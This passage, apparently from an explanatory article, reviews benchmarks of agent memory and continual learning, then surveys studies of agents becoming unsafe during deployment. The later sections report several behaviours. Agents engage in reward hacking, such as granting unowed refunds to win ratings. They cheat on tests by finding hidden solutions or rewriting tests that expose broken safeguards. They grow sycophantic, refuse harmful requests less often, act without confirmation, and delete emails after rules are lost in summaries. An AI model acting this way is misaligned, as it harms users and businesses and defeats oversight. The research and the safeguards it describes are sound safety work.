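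Newer models seem to learn faster in this sense. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). *EdgeBench* does not include a restart comparison for each model, but later models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, which more frequent guessing would not explain.

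### Six domains with something hidden to learn

*Continual Learning Bench*, or CL-Bench, addresses the second claim. Asawa and colleagues built six sequences of tasks, with 301 rounds in total. The rounds within each sequence share structure that a model can't know from training but can discover as it works through them.

| Domain | What the agent does | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | Reports the occupied frequencies after each of 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
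| Software repair | Fixes 19 bugs, first in one Python library, then in another | Where the code is and how to run its tests |
| Disease studies | Estimates patient survival 20 times, from five biased studies | Which traits affect survival in all the studies |
| Database questions | Answers 40 questions about product reviews | What the obscure table and column names mean |
| Poker | Plays 120 hands against three fixed strategies | Each opponent's weakness |
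| Sales forecasts | Forecasts furniture sales in 12 successive years | Growth rates shared by groups of products |

The designers invented the disease and renamed the database columns so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

The domains use different scoring scales, so averaging raw gains would make little sense. CL-Bench instead divides each gain by the room the system had left to improve:

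normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

In the database domain, a correct answer scores the fraction of 15 exploratory queries that the agent left unused, and a wrong answer scores 0. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.205 without memory and 0.551 with it. The maximum score is 1, so its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44%.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a memory method. The models were Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, and GPT-5.4. Under "plain history", the agent kept the whole conversation in its context. With a notepad, the model kept its own notes. Mem0 extracted and retrieved facts automatically, and ACE kept a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each ran as one long conversation and condensed it when it grew too long.

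The table shows normalised gains in percent for half of these combinations. The figures for each domain can be calculated from the published raw scores and maximums.

| Domain | Plain history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Plain history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 35 | 23 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Software repair | 23 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
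| Disease studies | 7 | −13 | 16 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Database questions | 25 | 44 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Poker | 3 | 7 | −25 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Sales forecasts | 71 | 65 | 75 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Mean | 25.4 | 23.9 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 8.6 |
| Cost of a full run | $30 | $39 | $32 | $18 | $18 | $63 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the improvement available to it. ACE had raised AppWorld scores by up to 17 points, but here it gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system.

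Dedicated memory systems have yet to show a consistent advantage over plain history. The paper makes the stronger claim that plain history beats them, which is true for ACE, and for the notepad with Sonnet and GPT-5.4. But Mem0 tied with plain history when both used GPT-5.4, with margins of error of 6 and 9 points on the two means, and the notepad did slightly better than plain history with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later revisions to the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain put Mem0 ahead of plain history, at 22.4% to 18.9%, and lowered the top figure to 24.1%.

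These models are fairly old. The leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026, so there are no newer results for the full set of domains. Newer models do well on at least the database questions, where Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory in Anthropic's own test.

### Why some domains showed almost no learning

Gains were largest where the agent only had to remember something it could no longer see. In the forecasting domain, each round shows one store's sales for the past year, and the older files disappear. An agent that keeps them can fit its forecasts to more data, even if it has drawn no lesson from them. Memory helps in a similar way in radio monitoring, where a transmitter may fall silent for many scans but still counts.

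Poker and the disease studies require the agent to infer a pattern from misleading evidence. A single poker hand reveals little about an opponent because much of the result depends on the cards. Each disease study has a biased sample of patients and its own column names, and the agent never sees its score. Experts considered the disease problem learnable, but no system made much progress on it.

In one run, a Sonnet agent with a notepad reached the fifteenth study, which lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had come across useful information about several of those variables in earlier studies but did not connect it to this one. It decided that the definitions "don't apply here" and submitted the same survival estimates for all 28 groups, earning almost nothing for the round.

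Other agents overreacted to the latest result. After a sales forecast scored 0.945, one agent decided it had been too optimistic about a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales for five years. The next score was slightly lower, so it switched to predicting growth of about 16% a year for the same product. An agent that had learned the long-run growth rate would have changed its forecast much less.

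### Reuse after a switch

Most CL-Bench domains change partway through. For example, the poker opponent switches strategy, and the database is migrated. Asawa and colleagues call each stretch between changes a variant, and they split the normalised gain into two parts. The first part comes from the first round of each variant and shows how well the agent reuses older knowledge, because the agent has had no feedback yet on the new conditions. The second part comes from the remaining rounds and shows how quickly the agent adapts. The whole gain is the sum of the two parts, each weighted by its share of the rounds.

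Sonnet with a notepad reused the most of what it had learned when the variant changed, while plain history and Claude Code adapted better within a variant. ACE and plain history with GPT-5.4 showed almost no reuse, so their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Written notes may therefore carry over to a new variant better than a long transcript does, even though the notepad produced smaller gains overall.

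The reuse measure uses very few rounds. Poker has five stretches in 120 hands, and the agent has no earlier experience to draw on in the first, which leaves only four hands to measure. When an old opponent returns, an agent that remembered it perfectly would probably still need a few hands to recognise it. A better test of retention would compare how quickly the agent recovers over the next ten or twenty hands with how quickly it did so when it first met that opponent.

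Each switch also happens within a single domain. No agent used its experience from poker in sales forecasting, for example, so CL-Bench provides little evidence for or against the third claim.

### Faster, but not necessarily better

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five newer agents sequences of related machine-learning research problems, such as forecasting traffic in different sensor networks. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem. In one condition it kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and in the other it started each problem afresh.

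Their main measure rewards finding good solutions early:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (best score so far at time t) dt

where B is the time allowed. Suppose that an experienced agent finds a solution worth 0.8 after 5 minutes and a fresh one finds an equally good solution after 15. Over 30 minutes, their values of U are 0.8 × 25/30 = 0.67 and 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40. Experience is worth 27 points on this scale, though the two final solutions are equally good.

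By this measure, experience helped all five agents. The gains ranged from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3, with 7.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 6.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24.0 points. At the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. The solutions that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finally chose scored almost a point lower with experience than without it.

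Whether the experience transferred therefore depends on when one measures performance. The head start would help an operator who pays by the hour or has customers waiting, but one who only needs the best possible model by the end of the day would gain almost nothing. Voyager's library of Minecraft programs similarly improved speed more than ability.

Most of these comparisons come from a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, the time-based gains varied by up to 7.1 points, more than that agent's average gain. The early lead of all five agents together is much harder to attribute to chance.

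In another test of whether the content of the experience mattered, agents received insights from relevant tasks, shuffled insights or no insights. Relevant insights changed how the agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result.

### Families of tasks with the same workflow

Office work often repeats a procedure with different material. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this with 20 families of eight or nine tasks. The tasks in a family follow the same steps, such as reading several ledgers, removing duplicates, computing balances and updating a workbook, but differ in files and subject matter. The agent starts each family with no written skills. After each task, it receives a description of what it got wrong, then adds, revises or deletes skills.

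The 11 models gained about 1.8 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 71.1%, or 14 more tasks out of 166, and MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained more than six points. Four models got worse. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 52.4% to 46.4%, even though it used its stored skills on 85% of tasks, more than any other model. The other three each completed one fewer task, a difference too small to be meaningful.

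The models differed more in their ability to fix a bad skill than in their ability to write one. When an agent stored a wrong procedure early in a family of tasks, it tended to repeat the mistake in later ones. Opus 4.6 usually kept about one skill per family and continued to revise it. The weaker Qwen models accumulated more than five, many of them overlapping, and got no benefit from them.

With all its earlier interactions in the context, Opus 4.6 solved 51.0% of the SkillFlow tasks, compared with 62.7% when it had no experience. In CL-Bench, earlier rounds contain facts that remain directly useful, such as the meaning of a column. In SkillFlow, only the procedure carries over, so a transcript consists mostly of old files and numbers that the agent must ignore. This plausibly explains why keeping the full history gave different results on the two benchmarks, though the experiments also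 used different models and software.

Yu and colleagues used the same tasks to separate the effect of their Recuris software from the effect of learning. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the software added 5.2 points before any learning, and learning added another 10.2. For three other models, learning added between zero and 2.0 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Anyone comparing only the finished system with the bare model would have attributed GPT-OSS-20B's entire 15.4-point gain to learning.

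Zhao and colleagues empty the skill library between task families, so their results concern transfer within a family. The earlier LifelongAgentBench also links its tasks through shared skills, in databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. *SkillEvolBench* (2026) is stricter. Each of its 30 families has three tasks for practising a procedure and three for testing it. One test changes the context, one includes a tempting shortcut, and one requires the agent to combine the procedure with others. An agent that has only memorised a fix should fail at least some of these tests.

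### When experience gets in the way

Experience with one kind of task can make an agent worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. The clearest case in CL-Bench is Sonnet playing poker with a notepad as its memory. Over 120 hands, it won 317 big blinds (the game's unit of betting) without memory but only 115 with the notepad, a drop of almost two-thirds.

A correct lesson can also hurt performance when an agent applies it to the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that repaired code from several recurring families of problems. The system tested every proposed skill before storing it. The researchers then kept the proposed skills and acceptance decisions the same and changed only which skills the agent could see. Average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when the agent could see only skills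 from the current family.

In 27 further sequences with the tasks in random order, an agent that stored skills separately for each task family scored 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never learned. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than no learning. It contained useful skills, but they hurt performance on other families enough to cancel the benefit.

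A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a skill raises success by 10 points on its own family and lowers it by 3 points on every other, because it distracts the agent. With five equally common families, the average effect is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4

points. If the agent sees the skill only when it applies, the effect is +2. The more varied an agent's work is, the more it depends on choosing the right memories, even if every memory is sound.

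Cheng and colleagues knew which family each task belonged to, but a deployed agent has to work that out, and real requests may belong to two families or none. For this reason, *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* mixes tool use, web tasks and long conversations in one stream. It finds limitations in systems with a single memory and proposes separate stores with a component that selects which one to use.

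Another safeguard is to check new lessons against old tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, a technical report from the company RELAI, Wang (2026) found that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the optimisation process checked for regressions.

An agent's gains also depend on how much earlier work it can reuse. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows, and compared them with ordinary sequences that did not guarantee this. Memory systems differed clearly on the designed sequences. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse. Results from a benchmark designed for reuse are therefore likely to overstate how much a memory system will help with an arbitrary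 queue of work.

### An exam in five levels

The *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on each other. More than 50 industry experts wrote the tasks. In one, an engineer's assistant reviews updates to a processor design, investigates a faulty counter, adapts a fix, checks the result for security problems and writes up the known faults for customers. The agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and any level it doesn't reach counts as failed.

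Claude Code with Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of model and software. It passed 42.2% of levels with one submission each, and 47.7% when it could see which category of requirements it had failed and submit a second time. Even with the second submission, it completed only 28 of the 120 tasks.

These scores mostly measure how well agents do difficult work, though the exam's name suggests they measure learning. The second submission tests whether an agent can use feedback on the same assignment, but it also gives the agent another chance. The agents kept their memory from one task to the next, but none were run with that memory wiped. The researchers acknowledge that they would need that comparison to find out what the retained knowledge contributed.

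Pass rates for individual levels don't isolate any benefit from experience either. With two submissions allowed, Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels and 66% to 85% of the later levels it reached, depending on the level. Later levels have more requirements, which should lower the rate, but the agent reaches them only in tasks it is already doing well at, which should raise it.

The absolute scores are also uncertain, because a submission must meet every requirement to pass, and a level has about 27. The automatic grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent, it would grade all 27 correctly only about 42% of the time. The true figure should be higher, because errors probably cluster in a few ambiguous requirements, but a single error could still fail a perfect submission.

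The exam gives good evidence that the software around the model matters. Six models ran in both the Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw harnesses. When allowed a second submission, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, and every model did better in Hermes-Agent. The difference could come from better memory or just from better tools.

### Which tasks benefit

Across these experiments, experience helped most when later tasks depended on specific facts that the model couldn't have known and could easily confirm, such as the meaning of a database column or the furniture shop's prefix. The agent has to discover such a fact only once, and can then use it without much judgement.

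Experience also helps when finding a workable approach takes up much of the available time, which is probably why the research agents made faster progress at the start. The benefit shrinks if an agent without that experience has enough time to find the same approach.

A shared workflow is a less reliable sign that adaptation will transfer. The SkillFlow tasks shared one by design, and most models still gained little. The agent has to separate the procedure from the details of one case and fix the procedure when it turns out to be wrong. Transfer is least likely when the agent must infer a general pattern from noisy results, as in poker, or when it can't tell which earlier tasks resemble the current one.

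These patterns come from comparing a few benchmarks after the fact. Shu and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, because they varied how much later tasks could reuse from earlier ones. *ContinualSkillBench*, with 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains, also found that working through them in sequence generally helped, but that gains varied a great deal between models and domains. So an operator can't assume that if one model improves this way on a kind of task, another model will too.

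### Other explanations for a gain

Even a comparison with a stateless baseline can mislead, partly because task order affects the results. *LifeMem* (2026) tested the same memory system with similar tasks grouped together and with all the tasks shuffled. Shuffling lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 44.1 to 39.6 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 48.0 to 44.3. Holding back new experiences until five of the same kind had accumulated recovered about half of the loss. WebArena's usual order, from easier to harder tasks, also inflated the measured benefit of memory. SkillFlow and ContinualSkillBench both arrange tasks by increasing difficulty, so their gains may not hold for a customer-service queue, where requests arrive in no particular order.

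The score-then-update rule deals with repeated tasks, but near-repeats are harder to handle. Two database questions with different wording may need the same query. Reusing the earlier query is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent understands the database.

Contamination, meaning that a model has already seen the test material in training, usually inflates scores more than gains. It raises the score both with and without memory, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the inflation. But contamination also leaves the model less to learn, which can reduce the gain. CL-Bench takes its software repairs from two public Python libraries, and models may know these well enough to need little help from experience, which could be one reason for the modest gains there.

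A more serious problem is that most memory systems need extra computation. *EdgeBench* and Qin and colleagues gave both sides the same amount of time, which is a fair comparison for someone paying for time. CL-Bench reports costs but does not equalise them. Its database questions give an agent a higher score for running fewer queries, but don't lower the score for the long history it reads to avoid them. ACE shows that spending more doesn't guarantee a gain, but some stateless agents might have improved with the same money spent on checking their work.

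Weak baselines can make a poor system look like a good learner. In the disease studies, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest normalised gain in the table, at 16%. But its estimates were much worse without memory than using each study's average survival rate for every patient group, and they were still worse with memory. Dividing gains by the room left for improvement, by contrast, favours systems that start strong. A rise of 0.1 counts as 12.5% for a system that starts at 0.2 and as 50% for one that starts at 0.8.

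Chance can also affect the baseline score. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with memory but only once without it, and their margins of error do not include chance variation in that single run. On software repair, four set-ups scored between 8.1 and 10.0 without memory, although all of them used GPT-5.4. Their gains with memory ranged from 0.6 to 3.0. ACE had the highest score with memory, 11.6, but gained only about half as much as Mem0, largely because ACE's baseline was the highest. Repeating the baseline runs could change the ranking by gain.

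The furniture shop could run a better test on its own customers by randomly sending half of the new cases to a copy of the agent without memory. Both copies would get the same mix of easy and hard requests in the same weeks. But if the agent resolves 70% of cases without memory, detecting an improvement to 75% with reasonable confidence requires about 1,250 cases in each group. Few of the experiments described here were close to that size.

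## Unsafe behaviour acquired during deployment

If the furniture shop ran that comparison, it would probably count a refund the customer wasn't owed as a resolved case. An agent with memory can learn from such cases and become less safe after passing its safety tests. People can also tamper with an agent's memory on purpose, but none of the failures below depends on that.

At the shop, it could happen like this:

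1. Before release, testers ask for refunds that break the shop's policy. The agent's memory store is empty, and it refuses every time.
2. Weeks later, a customer insists on a refund for a sofa bought two years ago. The agent gives in, and the customer rates it five stars.
3. The agent writes a note: "Offering a refund leads to a high rating."
4. Another customer complains that a lamp arrived a day late. The agent finds the note and offers a refund that the customer hadn't asked for.
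5. This customer also gives five stars, which the agent treats as further evidence for its rule.

The note is true, so checks for outdated notes would not catch it. The problem is the rating, which measures what customers like but not what it costs the shop.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same thing in a simulation. A customer-service agent served customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The researchers call this kind of unintended, harmful change "misevolution".

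### Chasing a score

Steps 3 to 5 are an example of in-context reward hacking. The agent acts, sees a score and adjusts its next action to raise it. Its weights stay fixed, but its behaviour moves away from what people wanted. For example, an agent that revises its social-media posts to attract more replies may make the posts angrier and harm its readers. *COBALT* (2026) credits the idea to several papers from 2024, including work by Pan and colleagues. It also finds that recent models still behave this way. When they received feedback from faulty tests that they could not edit, they often changed their programs to satisfy those tests.

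Memory can make a habit of cheating last. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Three of the five models cheated. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but once they had cheated, they almost always did so again. This may be only because they knew where to look, not because they had become more inclined to cheat. The experiments with shared records showed that agents can also pick up a cheat from a teammate's work.

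### Harmless experience, fewer refusals

An agent can become less safe without storing a shortcut like the refund note. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent draw up strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

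They also gave seven models invented histories in which a bad action had earned good feedback. On average, the models chose an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases with these histories and in none without them. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked in its invented history. Since the histories were designed to reward the wrong action, the results show how readily models follow such a pattern, but not how often it arises in practice.

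Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, followed this up by testing agents whose experience came only from harmless tasks. All seven models then carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On one set of browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer contexts don't explain the increase. In a further test, GPT-4o reached 51% with memories from *ReasoningBank*, the system that learns from successes and failures, but only 38% with extra instructions of the same length instead.

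The likely reason is that these memories describe how to complete tasks and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe. Some of the decline in safety came from greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe household cases, depending on the model, the agent had mainly learned the right output format from the memory, so it could now finish a harmful task it had previously failed at. Adding refusals to the stored memories reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse harmless requests.

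### Higher scores and lower trust

*TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness and trustworthiness together. Its agents started with empty memories and worked through 500 to 2,150 tasks in each of four areas: science, mathematics, code and tool use. After each task, the only feedback was whether the agent's answer was correct. After each stage, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on 298 to 946 separate items about safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, leaving out any of these that didn't apply to the area. The trust score is the percentage of items that the agent handled acceptably.

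Memory sometimes greatly improved task performance. Qwen3-32B solved 35.3% of AIME competition mathematics problems without memory and 78.0% with *ReasoningBank*, but its trust score fell from 55.0 to 50.7 over the mathematics tasks. The table gives trust scores with an empty memory and after the last stage. TAME is the researchers' own system.

| Area and model | ReasoningBank | TAME |
|---|---|---|
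| Science, Qwen3-32B | 80.2 → 79.9 | 82.3 → 81.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-32B | 55.0 → 50.7 | 58.2 → 56.9 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-32B | 77.5 → 76.2 | 81.2 → 79.5 |
| Code, Qwen3-32B | 46.2 → 39.5 | 52.2 → 52.2 |
| Science, GPT-5.2 | 81.3 → 79.8 | 81.7 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics, GPT-5.2 | 69.0 → 67.3 | 70.4 → 71.1 |
| Tool use, GPT-5.2 | 75.8 → 58.1 | 76.2 → 72.8 |
| Code, GPT-5.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 85.7 → 84.7 |

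With *ReasoningBank*, trust scores fell in all eight rows, by an average of 4.2 points. GPT-5.2's tool use accounts for about half of the total decline, with its privacy score dropping from 88.8 to 49.0. Memory also lowered task accuracy there. Several of the other declines are small enough to be due to chance.

TAME stores four things for each memory: the original question, the lesson, an estimate Q of its usefulness, and a written warning about its risks. When a new task arrives, the system finds memories of similar questions and picks those with the highest Q. Afterwards a language model judges how much each memory contributed to the result, as a number c between 0 and 1, and the system updates

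Q ← Q + 0.2 · c · (r − Q)

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A new memory starts at 0.5. If it contributes 0.9 to a success, Q rises to 0.59, and if it contributes only 0.1, Q rises to 0.51.

With TAME, trust fell by an average of only 1.1 points, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on AIME rose to 73.3%, compared with 58.7% for the best rival. But Q depends entirely on success. If the shop defined success as a five-star rating, the refund note would become more and more prominent, and only the written warning would restrain the agent. Those warnings seem to have little effect. Removing them lowered the trust score by 0.7 points after the first science stage and made no difference after the second. On code, Qwen3-32B reached a final trust score of 76.9 with an external safety guard, far higher than with TAME, though it solved slightly fewer tasks than with *ReasoningBank* alone.

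### Permissions that spread

Reasonable requests from users can also lead to unsafe behaviour. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

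The researchers then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment settings, in which checking first would have revealed a problem. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking less than 1% of the time. With its own notes, Sonnet acted without checking 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the type of task, and Opus did so 35% to 58% of the time.

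An agent overgeneralises in writing if its note covers situations to which the user's original words don't apply. It overgeneralises in reading if it acts on the note in a situation the note doesn't cover. Agents made both errors. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction behind them. When the agents read the raw transcript, which ruled out overgeneralising in writing, they still acted without checking in 10% to 60% of cases.

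Agents also learned to please users. After users who had suffered a loss asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 55% of the time if it was the user's, up from 21%, and it missed more errors in the user's mathematics. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, when it had notes from sessions in which other users complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them. The agents seem to have applied what users wanted on one occasion to work where it wasn't appropriate.

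A legitimate repair could have the same effect. Agents that had rightly updated outdated software tests later rewrote correct tests that were exposing broken safeguards. On a benchmark where passing requires cheating, such notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely changed Claude Fable 5's.

All these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the software loaded each note automatically and the researchers chose tasks to which the note shouldn't apply.

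### Rules lost in summaries

When a long task fills the context, the harness usually has a model summarise the history and continue from the summary. If the summary omits a rule, the agent no longer has it.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project rules in an 88-turn conversation, including a client's ban on a popular database tool. After one round of summarising, 91% of the rules survived. This fell to 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. The second round lost the largest share, about a third of the remaining rules, compared with 9% in the first and about a quarter in the third. The model kept working confidently and broke the rules it had lost.

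*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of memory systems over 50 sessions, using facts instead of rules. Agents that kept summarising their memory lost 22% to 88% of the facts, depending on the model. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 60%, while the older Haiku 4.5 lost 22%. Agents that ran a simple search over the raw history lost none, but when a fact had changed, they gave an outdated value more than half the time.

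Rules about conduct seem especially likely to disappear when an agent's conversation is summarised. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 real coding sessions. The first summary after an instruction dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building from its files, but a rule such as "don't touch the login code" may exist only in the conversation. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The cheating began before any summary, so the missing rules don't explain it.

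Two other experiments do connect lost rules to harmful actions. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before its history was summarised. Afterwards, when the user only asked it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. When the rule was repeated after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, perhaps because some summaries had already changed the task to deleting emails.

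*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that seven models never broke a rule they could see, but broke it 30% of the time after their context was summarised. In a smaller test, the choice of model for the agent made no difference if the summary was good. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Summarising led to far more violations of ordinary company policies, such as spending limits, than of rules against obviously dangerous actions, which models often refuse without being told. Chen used very short summaries, which are more likely to leave rules out.

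### Safeguards

The best-supported safeguard is to keep rules out of the summary. When Chen copied them back into the context word for word after each summary, violations returned to zero, and this added only about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message, which many harnesses preserve, were equally safe. Wang and colleagues had a model extract the user's rules and store them separately, and more than 90% survived, compared with an average of 17% in ordinary summaries. The extracted rules also need checking, because they can outgrow the space reserved for them. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes set-ups that appeared to keep every rule but had dropped an average of 57%.

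Protecting the shop's refund policy would not remove the agent's own note about ratings. Recording where each memory came from helps with such notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when memory systems merged notes, the merged note was presented as having more authority than its source in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions. The shop's note could be labelled "inferred from one rating" to distinguish it from company policy. A general reminder is less effective. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, unsafe choices in the invented histories fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

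Delaying writes to memory gives an agent time to learn how a task turned out. Tablan and colleagues let their banking agents save only after the verdict on a conversation, to keep confident mistakes out of memory, but didn't test the delay separately. At the furniture shop, the misleading rating arrived at once, so a delay would have helped only if the agent had also waited for someone to check the refund against the policy.

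A person could approve each lasting rule, but none of these studies measured how well that works. Reading the notes alone is unlikely to be enough, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's apparent breadth did not consistently predict how dangerously the agent acted on it. A reviewer would also need to see the conversation behind the note and test how the agent behaves with the note.

No one has directly measured versioned memory with rollback either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, raises the questions of what should become part of that state, when it should become authoritative, and how people can later revise or revoke it. Saved versions help mainly with revoking. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, restoring the copy from round 50 would have removed the lesson about refunds, along with everything else the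 agent had learned since. It would not have recovered the money, and the operator would first have had to notice the problem.

That requires repeated safety tests with the current memory loaded, just as an operator would retest a model after updating its weights. Tests every ten rounds revealed the sudden change at round 60, but a test of only ten requests can miss a smaller change. An agent that is unsafe 10% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance of passing all ten. With 30 requests, the chance falls to 4%. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents used remembered facts less accurately when a task depended on them than when a question asked for them directly. The shop should therefore test its agent by giving it an unjustified refund request to handle, because an agent that can state the refund policy correctly may still pay the refund.
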